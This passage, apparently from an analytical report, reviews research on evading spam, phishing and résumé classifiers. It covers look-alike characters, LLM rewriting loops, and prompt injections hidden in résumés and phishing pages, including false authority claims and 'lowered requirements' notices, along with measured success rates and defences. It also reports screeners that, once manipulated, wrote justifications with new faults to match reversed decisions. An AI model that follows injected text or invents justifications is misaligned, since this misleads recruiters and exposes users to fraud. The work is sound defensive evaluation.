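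Conventional programs that swap words and characters had a success rate of at most 3.9% on the modern systems. As Bethany and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison is a little unfair, because these programs need scores and had to be run on substitute models, with no guarantee that their changes would also work on the real targets. But a real attacker would often lack scores too, so the 3.9% is probably a better guide to practice than BERTAttack's 80% to 100%.

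### Spam filters under mild edits

Spam filtering is closer to the wholesaler's problem than classifying film reviews is. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, fine-tuned DistilBERT on a public collection of 5,574 text messages, keeping 558 for testing. Before any attack, the filter labelled 98.75% of the test messages correctly but missed 5 of the 71 spam messages.

They then made the same mild edits to a few spam messages, replacing some letters with similar-looking digits, adding spaces and appending a polite phrase. No message changed from spam to legitimate, and most spam probabilities hardly moved. The filter had missed one message in its original form, but the swapped characters raised its spam probability from near 0 to near 1, perhaps because disguised words are themselves typical of spam.

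Hummel and colleagues fixed the edits in advance and did not use a program to search for changes that worked against this filter. They therefore describe the experiment as a test of sensitivity and not as strong evidence about evasion. The experiment suggests that a careless attacker will often fail, but it used too few messages to estimate a success rate.

Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, ran a larger test with 300 spam messages. Their visible edits changed at most one character in each common spam keyword and left links, email addresses and phone numbers alone, so the messages could still work as spam. A BERT filter they trained was 99% accurate on the original messages and 94% to 97% accurate under several of these edits, but its accuracy fell to 41% when they replaced letters with look-alikes from other alphabets.

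Salman and colleagues also tested three spam-filtering apps for phones. Look-alike letters reduced the apps' accuracy from 79–90% to 40–43%, and extra spaces alone reduced it to 47–55%. To check whether the disguised characters would pass through the phone network unchanged, the researchers sent messages from a new SIM card to two phones. Look-alike and invisible characters arrived intact, but a trick that reverses the order of the displayed text did not, so they excluded it from the threats they considered realistic.

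Single-character edits often mislead a film-review classifier but rarely a good spam filter, partly because TypoAttack searches for an effective edit, using hundreds of queries per review. The texts probably matter too, because the label of a short review can depend on one adjective, whereas a spam message usually contains several signs of spam, and damaging one leaves the rest. Look-alike letters can damage all of them at once, unless the operator's software converts the letters back before classification.

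Filters also differ more than their accuracy on ordinary messages suggests. Among the free spam models that Salman and colleagues downloaded, one based on RoBERTa had 99.7% accuracy on unaltered messages and 17.6% on messages with look-alike letters. The accuracy of one based on BERT rose from 78% to 89% when they inserted letters.

### Rewriting by cooperating models

Typing errors and single synonyms leave most of a message unchanged, but language models can rewrite all of it. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) used language models to attack classifiers built by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3-70B a plain instruction to label a text.

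Their attack divides the work among copies of one language model. The first explains why the target would label a message as, for example, spam. The second turns the explanation into rewriting instructions, and the third rewrites the message. The fourth scores how similar the new text is to the original, from 1 to 10. A rewrite succeeds only if the target mislabels it and the similarity score is at least 7 for GPT-4o or 6 for Llama. After a failure, the copies get the result and try again, for up to eight rounds.

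Sultana and colleagues used 300 texts from one spam collection and 100 for each of the other tasks, and attacked only texts that the target had labelled correctly. The success rates below are from tests in which the same model was both attacker and target.

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Spam, larger collection | 47% | 61% |
| Spam text messages | 52% | 64% |
| False political claims | 65% | 100% |
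| Toxic comments | 75% | 86% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 97% | 99% |

An older attack, which asks a model for typing errors, synonyms or paraphrases but gives it no feedback, succeeded in about 0% to 1% of cases on the same texts. The newer attack probably did better because it included a specific reason for the original label and a chance to correct failures.

The attack cost only about $0.07 per text with GPT-4o. A simpler version that leaves out the first two copies cost $0.015 but was usually less successful against GPT-4o. The attacker needs only the label the target returns, and queries it about nine times at most. He may not need to query the target at all, because rewrites that evade one classifier can also evade another. Sultana and colleagues tested the successful rewrites on other classifiers not used in the attack. For text messages rewritten with GPT-4o, 86% of the successful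 rewrites also evaded the second classifier. Multiplying by the 52% success rate in the table gives a usable rewrite for about 44% of the messages, without querying the second classifier. However, that classifier was only about 90% accurate on unaltered spam, so some of the 44% would have got through anyway.

### Has size helped?

Larger models have resisted clumsy changes better. The attack without feedback succeeded at most about 1% of the time against GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. *LBA* compares label-only attacks limited to 50 queries per short review. They succeeded against 91% of the reviews on BERT but only 72% on a small variant of GPT-4o, where the attack that changed the fewest words had to change 20% of the words instead of 14%. However, two open models with seven billion parameters did no better than BERT, with attacks succeeding against 90% of the reviews on LLaMA 2 and 97% on Vicuna.

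Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, isolated the effect of size by fine-tuning models of the same family, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, on the same tasks. The attacks added a string of tokens to the end of each text without changing its words, so they resemble padding more than rewording. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam emails, the same attack worked better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Testing only film reviews would therefore have wrongly suggested that a bigger model solves the problem.

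Later work hasn't produced a clearer trend. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three sizes of a model that rates text quality. The middle one, with three billion parameters, was generally the hardest to mislead, but attacks that inserted sentences worked better on larger models. According to *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), existing tests give only limited evidence on whether the effects of typing errors and word changes carry over between model sizes and families.

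Published tests of reworded messages seem to stop at models of GPT-4o's generation (2024). Newer models resist injected commands better. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), injections succeeded in 11% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5, 56% against GPT-4o and 84% to 90% against three small open models. But a model's resistance to injected commands is a poor guide to its resistance to rewording. When Sultana and colleagues tested both attacks on GPT-4o, injected commands succeeded at most 6% of the time, while rewrites succeeded 47% to 97% of the time on the same tasks.

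When Sultana and colleagues used GPT-4o to attack Llama-3-70B, they got success rates of 48% to 93%, close to GPT-4o's rates against itself on most tasks. They conclude that success depends heavily on how well the attacker's model writes. If that is right, attackers' rewrites will improve as classifiers do, and the success rate can't be predicted from the progress of either one alone.

### Does the altered text keep its meaning?

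An attack counts as evasion only if the original label still fits the changed text. If a program turns a positive review into a negative one and the classifier changes its label, the new label is correct. Vitorino and colleagues did not have human readers check whether the original labels still fit, and they note that BERTAttack's replacements sometimes made a review less coherent.

*LBA* tested whether people still saw the original sentiment in altered reviews. Ten volunteers labelled 50 short reviews altered by each of five attack programs. They chose the original label for only 63% to 70% of them, depending on the program, when guessing would have been right about half the time. Some reviews may have been ambiguous from the start, but GPT-4o matched the original label for 92% of the unaltered reviews and at most 66% of the altered ones, so the changes explain most of the disagreement.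 The best program had a reported success rate of 94%, but the rate is nearer 66% if successes count only when readers still saw the original sentiment. For long reviews altered by the same program, readers chose the original label 91% of the time, presumably because a few odd words matter less among 200.

Sultana and colleagues used a language model for the check, then read some of the results themselves and found that the rewrites of hateful and toxic posts were less aggressive. In one example, the rewriter, instructed to remove any offensive language, replaced a slur in a tweet with "person". A human moderator might well agree that the new tweet is acceptable, so the 97% to 99% for hateful tweets largely measures how well a model can clean up a post. With false political claims, the rewriter sometimes invented context or weakened the claim. For example, it changed a statement that a congressman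 was responsible for a government loan guarantee to say that he had supported it, which may not be false in the same way.

The spam results are more convincing, because a softer sales pitch can still be spam. But the rewriter often replaced links, phone numbers and email addresses with placeholders. As Sultana and colleagues point out, a real attacker could put them back, but a link is also evidence of spam, so the classifier might have given the completed message a different label. Salman and colleagues avoided this problem in their visible edits by forbidding changes to links and contact details.

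In *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), three people checked 300 texts that current language models had rewritten to evade detectors of AI-written text, and judged at least 92% of them fluent and faithful to the topic. Being faithful to the topic is a looser standard than keeping the true label, but it is enough here because the label depends on who wrote the text, not on what it says.

Program code allows a stricter check, since a rewritten script either does the same thing or doesn't. In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026), a language model specialised in security correctly labelled a set of scripts as malicious, but missed all four versions in which the only change was a standard abbreviation for one command. It labelled all four correctly when a new prompt asked it to judge the script's overall purpose. Four scripts are far too few to estimate a success rate, but they are clear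 cases of the model mislabelling a script whose meaning hadn't changed.

### From film reviews to invoices

These tests often use film reviews because large labelled collections are free. Invoices and fraud reports are confidential, so few organisations would publish them. Even for phishing emails, *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (2026) reports that there has been comparatively little controlled testing of different kinds of classifier on the same manipulated messages.

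The film-review classifiers were vulnerable because they rely on tokens and learned decision boundaries, and an invoice classifier does too. The percentages from the film-review tests don't apply to invoices, because some differences between the two settings would raise them and others would lower them.

Laboratory tests make attacks look easier than they would be at the wholesaler's. The attacking programs usually get an answer to every query. When a test has only two labels, any change of label counts as a success, but the fraudster needs one particular label out of four. A sentence about a film may contain only one clue to its label, while a false invoice has a sender, an account number and a demand, some of which other software may check.

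But the laboratory rules can also make attacks look harder than they are. A review has to keep its sentiment, which depends on its wording, so a program that rewrites the review freely destroys the sentiment. A false invoice stays false however it is reworded, because the wholesaler still doesn't owe the money, and the fraudster can change any number of words. The rewriting attacks of Sultana and colleagues and of Bethany and colleagues are therefore better models for invoices than BERTAttack. Their success rates against spam classifiers and modern fact-checking systems, about 20% to 64%, are a more sensible range for the wholesaler to consider than 10% to 100%. That range is still a guess, since neither test used an invoice.

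An insurer might use a classifier to sort customers' accounts of a theft into plausible and doubtful. A dishonest customer would have to keep his story and change how he tells it. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment close to this situation, in which people and language models rewrote statements to mislead a classifier that separates true accounts from false ones. The people's versions reduced its performance more, so tests that use only attack programs may underestimate what a practised liar can do. Two simple classifiers could tell rewritten statements from originals well above chance, but the researchers had trained them on examples of both, and an insurer would normally see only the version that the customer sends.

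## Laboratory tests that hide instructions or extra text in business documents

A job applicant who lacks the required experience gains little by swapping synonyms, because the experience is still missing from the résumé. He can, however, keep the visible résumé unchanged and add text that only the software will read. Researchers have tested such additions in résumés, phishing websites and phishing emails, always against prompted classifiers. The share of documents that were mislabeled ranges from about 1% to almost 100%. Much of this variation comes from differences in how the researchers built the tests and counted successes.

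### Hidden additions to résumés

In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues collected 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job postings in 14 fields, including technology, finance, healthcare and education. A program that compares texts by meaning matched each profile with up to five similar jobs. The researchers treated each match as a job application, drew 150 at random and asked language models to label each one "strong match", "potential match" or "not a match".

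The researchers then added four kinds of text to the profiles. The first was a single line, presented as an instruction, that declared the candidate a strong match. The second was a list of skills copied from the job posting, repeated several times and formatted so that a person would not see it. The third was an invented previous job that required exactly those skills. The fourth was a false notice that the employer had lowered the requirements, for example to entry level. An attack succeeded if the model gave the altered profile a higher label than the original.

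The table shows the success rates, averaged over four places in the profile. Some models appear twice because the researchers varied how much intermediate reasoning these models could write out before answering.

| Model | Instruction | Invented job | Keywords | Lowered requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 23% | 33% | 14% | 68% |
| Qwen3 8B, without reasoning | 33% | 46% | 23% | 81% |
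| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 27% | 9% | 49% |
| DeepSeek R1 (8B version) | 30% | 38% | 19% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 16% | 21% | 9% | 74% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 12% | 29% | 7% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39% | 29% | 14% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 19% | 8% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13% | 40% | 7% | 98% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 21% | 17% | 9% | 38% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 92% | 97% | 94% | 96% |
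| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 83% | over 99% | 82% | over 99% |

In the bottom two rows, hidden keywords raised 82% and 94% of the labels, compared with at most 23% in the other rows, and the text's position in the profile made almost no difference. Mu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's safety training may be responsible, because it teaches models to judge whether an answer is harmful, and a hiring label is harmless. But the same pattern would appear if these two set-ups had given the original profiles unusually low labels, or if almost any added text raised the label. Adding harmless text to some profiles would have tested this. GPT-5 mini with high reasoning had the lowest average success rate in the table, so the newer generation of model alone does not explain the pattern.

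In the other ten rows, the average success rate is 61% for the false notice of lowered requirements, 30% for the invented job, 21% for the instruction and 12% for keywords. The false notice may have worked best partly because it was the longest addition, while the instruction was only one line. The notice repeated its claim in several forms and in places also told the model which label to give, so it combined data injection with instruction injection. A test with additions of equal length would show whether the kind of claim matters as much as the averages suggest.

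Where the added text was placed mattered less than what it said. In the same ten rows, additions to short fields such as the candidate's name or current position succeeded in 36% of cases on average. The rate was 32% both at the end of the résumé and at the start of the candidate's "About" text, and 24% at the end of the "About" text. Mu and colleagues call the end of the résumé consistently the most effective place, but it ranked first in only four of the ten rows.

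Some rates also seem to come from fewer tests than the design implies. With 150 profiles and four places, each rate in the table should be based on 600 tests. But all sixteen rates for Qwen3 without reasoning, half of them measured with a defence, are multiples of 1.25%, as they would be with 80 tests. That row may therefore cover only 20 profiles.

### The labels before the attack

An attack can't raise a candidate who already has the top label, so its success rate depends on how generous the model was before the attack. Mu and colleagues compared three models on 463 unaltered applications. DeepSeek's model gave 34% of the candidates the top label, Qwen3 without reasoning gave it to 19%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it to 1%. In the table, the success rates for lowered requirements are similar for DeepSeek's model (53%) and Gemini (51%). If the attacked profiles had a similar mix of labels,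 though, the attack raised about 80% of the candidates whom DeepSeek's model could still promote and only about half of those whom Gemini could. Under the same assumption, Qwen3's 81% would mean that the attack raised nearly every candidate it could.

In the same comparison, all three models gave the same label to only 21% of the applications when there was no attack. DeepSeek's model rated 80% of the candidates a potential or strong match, while Gemini rated only 20% that highly. The employer's choice of model therefore affects an honest applicant's chances more than most of the hidden additions affect a dishonest applicant's.

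People disagreed too. Three annotators with experience in hiring for software and machine-learning jobs labelled 61 applications, and all three chose the same label for only 20. For 19 of those, the label was "not a match". These 19 are the study's most convincing evidence, because any higher label is clearly a mistake. Without an attack, the models called 5.3% of these candidates a potential or strong match. With an attack, they did so in 42.2% of cases, averaged over all models, kinds of text and places. That average includes the two GPT-5 set-ups in which almost every attack succeeded, and 19 applications are few, so the true figure for a typical model could well be lower. The gap is still too wide to blame on disagreement about what makes a good candidate.

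### False authority and lowered standards

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, avoided disputed labels by generating their own résumés. For each of 14 jobs in India, from software engineer to orthopaedic surgeon, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 write a résumé that met every requirement in the job description. They then removed required qualifications to create weaker versions. Experts in the relevant fields agreed with the intended order of the versions in about 80% of their judgements.

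The researchers used three kinds of attack. In a direct override, a passage in the résumé tells the model that a manager has already chosen the candidate and that it should shortlist him. In a false claim of authority, the passage cites an approved exception that waives the missing qualifications. The third kind describes the review as preliminary and tells the model to accept related experience as enough, without asking for a particular decision. The researchers placed the passages at the top, in the middle or at the end of the résumé.

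With no protection, three of the four models often followed the hidden instructions. Roy and colleagues put the risk at about 96%, which probably reflects the worst cases rather than the average, since the fourth model resisted better. The fourth was apparently GPT-OSS-120B, the only model that both studies tested. A short warning that the résumé was not a source of instructions stopped every attack on GPT-OSS-120B.

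That fits the earlier results of Mu and colleagues, where direct instructions succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B in only 12% to 16% of cases. But attacks that lowered the requirements succeeded in 66% to 74%, so this model shouldn't be called safe. Both studies also found that models differ widely and that text about the employer's rules can work as well as text about the candidate. Roy and colleagues' overall figure combines the three kinds of attack, so it can't confirm that changing the standard works better than giving a command.

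The audit also tests dishonest insiders, whom the other tests leave out. For example, a recruiter may have permission to request an assessment but not to waive a requirement. When Roy and colleagues gave the models only the hiring rule, with no list of who was allowed to change it, the models complied with 65% of unauthorised requests to drop a requirement and shortlist someone. The rate fell to about 1% once the prompt contained permission rules and marked the user's text. At the wholesaler, the equivalent would be a clerk who types a note telling the mailbox classifier to treat a friend's invoice as approved.

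Roy and colleagues also checked the reasons the models gave for their decisions. They examined 2,191 comparisons in which the model's original decision was the opposite of what the attacker wanted. The attack reversed 93 of these decisions, and in all 93 cases the written justification had a new fault. In one case, the model shortlisted a candidate it had previously rejected, changed its finding on a missing qualification from "not met" to "met", and wrote a new explanation to match. When the decision stayed the same, new faults appeared in only 8 of 2,098 cases. Many of the comparisons included protections, which presumably kept most decisions from changing, so 93 in 2,191 is not a success rate for undefended systems.

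Some of these screeners were lenient even without an attack. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from each résumé and asked the models for a yes-or-no decision. Nemotron-3-Ultra shortlisted the weaker version less often than the original in only 14% of the jobs and MiniMax-M3 in 36%, compared with 79% for GPT-OSS-120B and 86% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For one software job, MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score from 72.0 to 59.5 but still shortlisted every version, so an unqualified applicant would not have needed to manipulate it.

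### Excuses on phishing websites

Phishing tests are easier to judge than hiring tests, because whether a login page is fake doesn't depend on the reviewer's taste. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) imitated the login pages of ten companies that phishers often impersonate. They gave each page a meaningless random web address, which should make the fake easier to recognise. Four language models received each page's code, a screenshot and the address, and had to answer in a fixed format whether the page was phishing. Before the attack, all four models recognised every page, in five trials each.

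The researchers wrote 25 messages and placed each one in eight different spots, including the page title, comments in the code, and text in nearly the same colour as the background. With ten companies, this produced 2,000 pages. Thirteen of the messages tried to change the model's judgement, either by giving a harmless explanation for the page or by assigning the model a new role with weaker standards. The other twelve tried to break the process by provoking a refusal, asking for the answer in the wrong format, or setting a task so long that the model might never reach its answer.

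To test whether the results held for real pages, Koide and colleagues also added nine messages to each of 25 live phishing sites that all the models had recognised. The table gives the share of pages that the models still detected.

| Model | Before the attack | Imitated pages, simple prompt | Imitated pages, detailed prompt | Real sites, simple prompt | Real sites, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
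| GPT-5 | 100% | 60% | 90% | 48% | 79% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 100% | 35% | 24% | 30% | 56% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 15% | 24% | 22% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 35% | 45% | 33% | 55% |

The detailed prompt came from an earlier phishing detector and told the model how to inspect the address, the appearance and the code. It helped GPT-5 a great deal but made Grok 4 Fast worse on the imitated pages. Results on the real sites were broadly similar, so the simplified templates probably did not cause the weakness. But this test used only real sites that every model had caught with every prompt, so it left out pages that were hard to recognise from the start.

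Messages that gave a harmless excuse, such as that a university had built the page for security training, worked best, succeeding in 58% of cases against GPT-5 and 97% against Grok 4 Fast with the simple prompt. This is data injection, and it works because the classifier is supposed to weigh what the page contains. The wholesaler's fraudster could do the same by adding a note that the purchasing department has already confirmed his new bank details, which a classifier that reads only the message can't check.

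Messages in the page's code generally worked better than faint text or text inside images, probably because weaker models could not read the faint text. A model that reads screenshots better may notice more signs of phishing, but it also reads more of the attacker's hidden text.

When Koide and colleagues left the page unchanged and put the message only in the web address, the attack succeeded in 20% of cases against GPT-5, 34% against Grok 4 Fast and 22% against Llama 4 Maverick, but never against Gemma 3. In a smaller test, with 40 pages, they attacked single steps of older phishing detectors, such as working out which company a page imitates. Success rates ranged from 2.5% to 25%. A narrower task seems harder to manipulate.

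### Commands in phishing emails

Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) found much lower rates in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*. They first measured the accuracy of three models on 1,000 legitimate and 1,000 phishing emails. Then they had GPT-4o rewrite phishing emails that all three models had caught in more professional language, which left 189 usable emails. They also tested commands in the email body, such as a supposed notice from an administrator, by adding one command to the 1,000 original phishing emails and each of six commands to the 189 reworded ones.

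| Model | Accuracy on 2,000 ordinary emails | Reworded phishing emails detected | Original phishing emails with one command detected | Reworded phishing emails with a command detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 98.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94% | 87.3% | 98.7% | 97.1% |
| Grok-3 | 88% | 100% | 87.7% | 98.4% |

The single command seems to have had little or no effect on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which missed 4.2% and 1.3% of the emails that contained it. Their ordinary error rates were 5% and 6%. The comparison is rough because those error rates include false alarms as well as missed phishing. It is particularly misleading for Grok-3, which missed 12.3% of the emails with the command and had an ordinary error rate of 12%. In a smaller test, Grok-3 caught 97.5% of phishing emails and raised about two false alarms for every correct one. If most of its ordinary errors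 were false alarms, the command may have made it miss more phishing.

The results for the reworded emails are more surprising. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 24 of the 189 emails that contained no command. At the same rate, it would have missed about 144 of the 1,134 versions with a command, but it missed only 33. GPT-4o missed 13 of those versions, when about 48 would have been expected. The most likely explanation is that a notice telling the reader to treat an email as safe is itself a strong sign of phishing. Only Grok-3 did slightly worse, missing 18 emails with a command and none without.

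Hasan and colleagues conclude that attacks succeed in 10% to 40% of cases, but the results of their injection tests range from 1.1% to 12.3%. The largest effect they found was on legitimate emails translated into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 24% of these on average, compared with 2.4% in English, and Grok-3 wrongly flagged 43%, up from 24%. The models still caught at least eight of the nine phishing emails in each language. A wholesaler that receives emails in Bangla from suppliers in Dhaka would probably notice the false rejections long before it noticed a prompt injection.

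### What the researchers counted and what the attackers knew

The phishing results differ so much partly because the studies treated broken answers differently. Koide and colleagues counted every answer other than a valid "phishing" as a success for the attacker, including refusals and answers in the wrong format, so a garbled reply would raise their success rate. Hasan and colleagues left out answers from which they could not extract a label.

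For an operator, the effect of an attack that prevents a usable label depends on what the software does next, which neither study tested. If the software lets the page or message through, Koide and colleagues' count is right. If it sends the item to a person, the attacker has only caused a delay. Nearly half of Koide and colleagues' 25 messages were meant to break the process, so the software's response could change the overall rate considerably.

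The résumé studies counted changed decisions. Mu and colleagues treated any higher label as a success, so moving from "not a match" to "potential match" counted as much as reaching "strong match". At an employer with many good applicants, only a "strong match" might lead to an interview. They also ran the models at default settings, which usually involve some randomness, and did not report how often a model raised its label when it read the same unaltered profile twice. Some of the lowest success rates, such as the 7% to 9% for hidden keywords, may therefore be partly random variation.

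Barach also counts changed outcomes, but his figures can't be compared with the others because his undefended screener is a simple program, not a language model. It was written to obey any command that reaches its instructions, so all 72 manipulated résumés succeeded against it.

The attackers in these studies wrote their additions in advance and could not query the system to improve a message that failed. Real applicants and phishers usually face the same limit, so the tests are realistic in this respect.

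In another respect, the attackers had an unfair advantage, because many of the messages used information an outsider would not have. The commands in the résumé and email tests contained the exact label names, and some in *Can AI Judge You?* also contained the candidate's internal number. A real applicant has to guess whether the screener answers "strong match", "shortlist" or 87 out of 100. Excuses and invented experience don't require this knowledge. The keywords in Mu and colleagues' study came from the job posting, which any applicant can read.

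The choice of models also limits the comparison. The two phishing studies and the résumé benchmark used models from 2024 and 2025. Roy and colleagues tested newer open models in 2026 and found that they still often followed hidden instructions when the prompt contained no protection. None of the four studies tested the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

### From a high rate to a working system

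The laboratory tests mostly assume that hidden text survives extraction from the file, which Barach names as a condition for the attack. Mu and colleagues put the hidden text in the prompt along with the formatting code that hid it, and some of the text was labeled as hidden. A real system might discard such text, and then the attack would fail. Or it might discard only the formatting, leaving the model with an ordinary-looking list of skills and no sign of a trick. The attack's success rate in real systems could therefore be higher or lower than the measured rate.

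The operator's system prompt matters at least as much. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested eleven models with ten system prompts on phishing emails that contained no injected commands. GPT-4o mini missed fewer than 1% of the emails when the prompt stressed security and 97% when it stressed efficiency. If a few sentences from the operator can change the miss rate that much, a success rate measured with one researcher's prompt is a poor guide for a company that has written its own, and the company would have to repeat the test on its own system.

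Even when attacks often succeed, a screener's ordinary mistakes can let through more unsuitable applicants than the attacks do if few applicants hide text. Suppose that 1,000 clearly unsuitable people apply for a job and that 1% of them add hidden text, which is about the share that Zhang and colleagues found among real résumés. At the rates that Mu and colleagues measured on clearly unsuitable candidates, the screener would wrongly promote about 4 of the 10 applicants who hid text and 52 of the 990 who did not. The estimate of 4 is probably too high, since most real additions contain no command and hidden keywords were the weakest attack. If 10% of applicants hid text, the screener would wrongly promote about 42 of them and 48 of the others.

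Hiring often involves ranking candidates as well as labelling them, and a higher label helps an applicant only if the others don't get one too. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that injected self-promotion reliably moved a résumé up the ranking when the candidates were similar in quality and few of them used it. The gain shrank towards zero as more candidates injected text. When the injection works, it therefore mainly harms honest candidates of about the same quality.

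Phishing is more worrying, because one successful page may be enough to steal a password. The attacker writes every malicious page and can put the same excuse on all of them with almost no effort, so the share of manipulated pages could rise from nearly none to nearly all. Koide and colleagues searched for such pages in real use and found no clear examples, but in their tests with the simple prompt, the models went from catching every phishing page to missing between 40% and 85% of them once the excuse was added.

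No human reviewer took part in any of the attacks, so the tests measure wrong labels, not wrong hires, stolen passwords or paid invoices. The models also had no access to files or mailboxes from which an attacker could have extracted confidential data. Litvak distinguishes a model that advises a person from one that acts alone. In his test the model decided whether to follow the link in an email, so a single mistake was enough for the attack to succeed.

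A person who makes the final decision can still stop the attack, but only by checking the original document. The false justifications that Roy and colleagues found would mislead a recruiter who reads only the model's summary. A recruiter who opens the résumé would see that the five years of experience mentioned in the summary are not on the page.

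## Tests of defences

Most of the defences that researchers have tested work inside the software, before or during classification, because an employer whose recruiters read every résumé would have little reason to buy screening software. Tests need to measure the share of legitimate texts a defence wrongly rejects as well as the share of attacks it stops, because legitimate texts usually far outnumber manipulated ones.

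### Cleaning the text first

Converting incoming text to a standard form undoes many tricks that use look-alike letters and invisible characters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a detector of machine-written text, replaces look-alikes using a hand-picked table of Cyrillic, Greek and stylised Latin characters. It then makes quotation marks and dashes uniform, strips accents, deletes invisible formatting characters and merges repeated spaces. The table is necessary because the standard Unicode conversion treats the Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" as different letters and leaves both unchanged.

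Cleaning the text undoes nearly all the effect of invisible characters and look-alike letters. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), which also concerns machine-written text, reports that cleaning exactly restored 97% of the documents with inserted invisible characters. One detector had wrongly flagged 98.5% of the human-written documents with such characters as machine-written, and cleaning cut that share to 1.0%. With look-alike letters, cleaning brought detection back to between 86% and 104% of its original level. When the attack also swapped words, detection recovered to only 16% to 91%, because a table of characters can't restore the original words.

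Published success rates for attacks that use look-alike letters therefore often reflect whether anyone cleaned the text rather than how good the classifier is. The spam-filtering apps that lost about half their accuracy to such letters may not have cleaned the text.

Cleaning can also change too much. The Unicode standard's much longer list of confusable characters corrected 98% of the substituted characters in the same tests, compared with 62% for a hand-picked list. But the longer list did not restore detection, and it increased false accusations against unaltered human texts for four of the nine detectors, while the shorter list increased them for none. In one collection, the longer list rewrote 15% of the clean documents and the shorter list 3%. At the wholesaler, stripping accents would turn the supplier "Müller" into "Muller", which probably makes no difference to the classifier but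 could cause errors in a program that looks up suppliers by name.

The timing of the cleaning also matters. An earlier version of *DeBERTa-ConPara* cleaned its training texts too, which removed the altered examples the model could have learned from. The later version trains on raw text and cleans only the texts it classifies.

Misspellings need a different kind of cleaning. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) added a spelling corrector and a program that splits run-together words, so that "apayment" becomes "a payment". They tested this cleaning on five conventional classifiers, which are simpler than language models. An attack program put typing errors into about 500 phishing emails, and 431 of them fooled one of the simplest classifiers. After cleaning, that classifier recognised 94% of the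 431. A version without the spelling corrector recognised 16% of the emails that had fooled it. The gain was smaller for a classifier that compares each email with its nearest neighbours (from 17% to 47%), and another classifier did slightly worse with the corrector.

Kulal and colleagues' results on ordinary emails are mixed, although they conclude that the extra cleaning consistently improved their classifiers. Their best classifier, a small neural network, caught 93% of phishing emails with the extra cleaning and 90% without it. Its reported precision and recall imply that the cleaned version wrongly flagged about 5.5% of legitimate emails, up from 3.6% without the extra cleaning. Of the wholesaler's 4,950 legitimate emails a day, it would wrongly flag nearly 100 more.

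The 94% also overstates the defence's effectiveness, because the attack program finished before the cleaning began. Defences do better against fixed attacks like this than against adaptive ones because they only have to stop texts that were not designed to get past them, whereas a real attacker who fails can try something else.

### A warning in the prompt, or more training

Cleaning the text does not remove a correctly spelled command or excuse. Some detectors catch hidden additions by comparing the visible page with the extracted text, but visible additions still reach the model. Another approach is to make the model disregard these additions.

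*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* tests two defences for résumé screening. One adds a sentence to the screener's prompt telling the model to label as "not a match" any candidate who tries to cheat. The other, FIDS (Foreign Instruction Detection through Separation), uses fine-tuning. The researchers took 10,000 ordinary instructions with accompanying text, not chosen for relevance to hiring, and inserted an unrelated instruction from another example between two sentences. The model learned to point out the stray instruction and not follow it. The insertions were usually harmless, such as a request to list smartphone features, so the model had to learn to notice instructions that didn't belong in the text, not just malicious ones.

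The table shows how often each kind of addition to a résumé led to a higher label. The last row shows the share of unaltered applications that the screener labelled a potential or strong match.

| | No defence | Warning | FIDS | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 31% | 19% | 16% | 9% |
| Invented job | 41% | 21% | 25% | 7% |
| Keywords | 16% | 8% | 12% | 7% |
| Lowered requirements | 81% | 81% | 55% | 41% |
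| Average of the four | 42% | 32% | 27% | 16% |
| Unaltered applications accepted | 46% | 34% | 36% | 27% |

Mu and colleagues report attack reductions of 10.1% for the warning, 15.4% for FIDS and 26.3% for the combination, all in percentage points. The warning prevented 24% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, FIDS 36% and the combination 62%.

False rejections, also in percentage points, were 12.5 for the warning, 10.4 for FIDS and 19.4 for the combination. The paper's abstract omits the figure for the combination. As a share of the 46% of candidates whom the undefended screener accepted, false rejections were 27% for the warning, 22% for FIDS and 42% for the combination.

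Suppose again that 1,000 people apply and 1% of them hide text. The combined defence would stop about 3 of the 10 cheats and turn away about 190 honest applicants whom the screener would otherwise have let through. These two numbers would be equal only if about 42% of applicants hid text.

Both sides of that comparison are uncertain. A "false rejection" here is a departure from the undefended model's label, and nobody checked whether that label was right, so some of the 190 may have deserved rejection. The attack figures probably overstate the defence's benefit, because a screener that has become stricter with everyone will also promote fewer cheats, even if it is no better at recognising them.

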